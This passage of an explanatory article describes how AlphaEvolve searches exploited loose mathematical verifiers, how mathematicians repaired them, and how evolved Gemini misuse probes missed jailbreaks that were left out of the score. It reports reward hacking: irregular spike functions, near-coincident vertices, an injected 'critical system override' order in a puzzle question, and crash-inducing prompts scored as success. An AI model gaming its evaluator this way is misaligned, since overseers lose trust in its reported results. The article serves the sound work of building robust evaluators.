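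The user asked about partial scores, and the team member suggested giving credit for sets that covered almost everything. The user thought counting the cut edges was natural, but warned that cutting 99 per cent of them is very different from cutting them all. The team member proposed a "pretty high" penalty for missed edges, which would let the search move around while still favouring complete solutions.

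They didn't give a number, but we can work one out for a cube. Let the score be the number of hyperplanes plus r for each missed edge, where lower is better. At r = 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss three edges score 5.3 and beat six that miss none, which score 6. At r = 2, the same five score 11 and lose to the six.

The penalty is exact for any r above 1. One extra hyperplane can always cut a missed edge, so a candidate with k hyperplanes and m missed edges can be completed by adding at most m hyperplanes. The completed solution scores at most k + m, which is less than the incomplete candidate's score of k + rm, so an incomplete candidate can never have the best possible score.

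This doesn't remove the difficulty the user pointed out. Five hyperplanes that miss one edge may be arranged quite differently from any five that miss none, so improving the partial score may lead to a dead end. Users also added separate checks to their experiments, such as recording the best score among candidates with no violations.

### How mathematicians repaired their verifiers

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe cheating in more detail in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

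In the standard set-up, each candidate is itself a search program that may try millions of constructions within a time limit of, for example, 100 seconds. The search is therefore much more likely to find a rare flaw in the evaluator (called a verifier) than it would be if each candidate proposed only one construction.

The first problem they attempted involved finding a function with certain integrals, which the verifier estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score. If a verifier samples a function at 1,000 points, for example, a narrow spike between two of those points adds nothing to the estimate, and a spike on one of them adds far too much.

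Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes. The integral of a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width, so the verifier can calculate it without sampling. They haven't rerun that problem, but the same restriction worked well on related ones.

In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project he co-wrote, Terence Tao (2025) describes a search for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place. This passed because if four points are within a billionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any fifth point differ by at most a billionth.

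The repaired verifier scales the polygon to a fixed size and divides the error by the square of the shortest side. If that side is a thousandth of a unit long, the error is multiplied by a million. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which each vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist. It found none in which each vertex has four, so its earlier apparent success was due to the loose tolerance.

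Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which gives a range that must contain the true value. Exact arithmetic is slower, so on one problem the team compared a fast, less accurate verifier with a slow, reliable one. Where uncertainty remains, Tao advises scoring the worst case. For the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. A verifier that checked only selected moments could have missed a sofa passing through a wall between those moments. With the stricter rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the optimal sofa.

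In one problem about networks, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible share of triangles for every share of edges. It proposed 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. The area soon came out smaller than the proven minimum, because the true curve bulges above the straight lines in places. AlphaEvolve had placed the points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

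For example, a large network with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, while one with two thirds must contain at least 22.2 per cent of all possible triangles. A straight line between these two points gives 11.1 per cent at 58.3 per cent of edges, but the proven minimum there is 11.9 per cent.

The repair uses two facts about the true curve. It never falls as the share of edges rises, and it never rises more than three times as fast as that share. Starting from the left-hand point, the curve can reach at most 3 × 8.3, or 25 per cent, by halfway. Because it never falls, its value there can't exceed the 22.2 per cent at the right-hand point. The new verifier therefore uses 22.2 per cent, which is much too high but gives the candidate no undeserved credit. Adding points in between brings the estimate closer to the truth, and with this score AlphaEvolve converged on the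 correct curve.

A language model inside the evaluation can be a weak point too. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote questions for weaker models in a logic puzzle. Commenters on Tao's post noticed that a question with a perfect score contained an announcement of a "critical system override" and an order for the model to tell the truth.

### Telling a discovery from an exploit

The team spotted the error in the network problem because someone had already proved the minimum. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record could be an exploit or a discovery.

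In one case, a surprising result was correct. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results suggested that more constants would work. When they inspected the polynomials, they realised they had overlooked that one of their own conditions forces the roots to add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities they proposed, which they would have missed if they had dismissed every unexpected score as cheating.

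A correct score can also mislead. On a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that did slightly better than the known pattern of growth. The team concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the sets and would become negligible as they grew.

Mathematicians can often settle such questions after the search. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes two options, confirming a result entirely by computer or having an expert certify it. For the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve increased the best known number of spheres in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its arrangement was approximate, but once the remaining overlap was small enough, the team could prove that an exact arrangement existed.

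A final check like this keeps a false result out of the literature, even if the verifier used during the search was too lenient. It can't recover the wasted computing time or the valid candidates that selection discarded in favour of ones that exploited the verifier. It also works only when someone can prove the result correct, which is rarely possible for a classifier or a robot controller.

### Evolving misuse detectors for Gemini

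Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve on a problem where no proof was available. They wanted better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One run produced about 2,500 designs. The weighted error on test data fell from 3.53 per cent for the starting design to 2.53 per cent for the final one, about the same as the best probes the researchers had designed themselves.

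Some of the improvement during the search was luck, because a probe's score depends on the random numbers used to start its training, and selection favours lucky scores. The team reduced this problem by training each design several times, and they advise others to track measures that the search does not optimise.

The score used in the search did not include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) or false alarms on very long harmless prompts.

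| Measure left out of the score | Starting design | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| False alarms on long prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The evolved probes were better on one of these measures and worse on the other two. The score alone did not show that the early design missed over 40 per cent of known jailbreaks.

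In a separate search for new jailbreaks to test the probes, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, much as an earlier evaluator had given full marks when the answer files were missing. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem.

Kramár and colleagues found that such surprises were common. They typically started with a small run, investigated why the other measures lagged behind the score, fixed the evaluator and tried a larger run. This process takes considerable work. It also gradually makes the extra measures less independent, as happens with held-out tests when a team uses them to choose patches, so the team needs some test data that it doesn't look at until the last run has finished.
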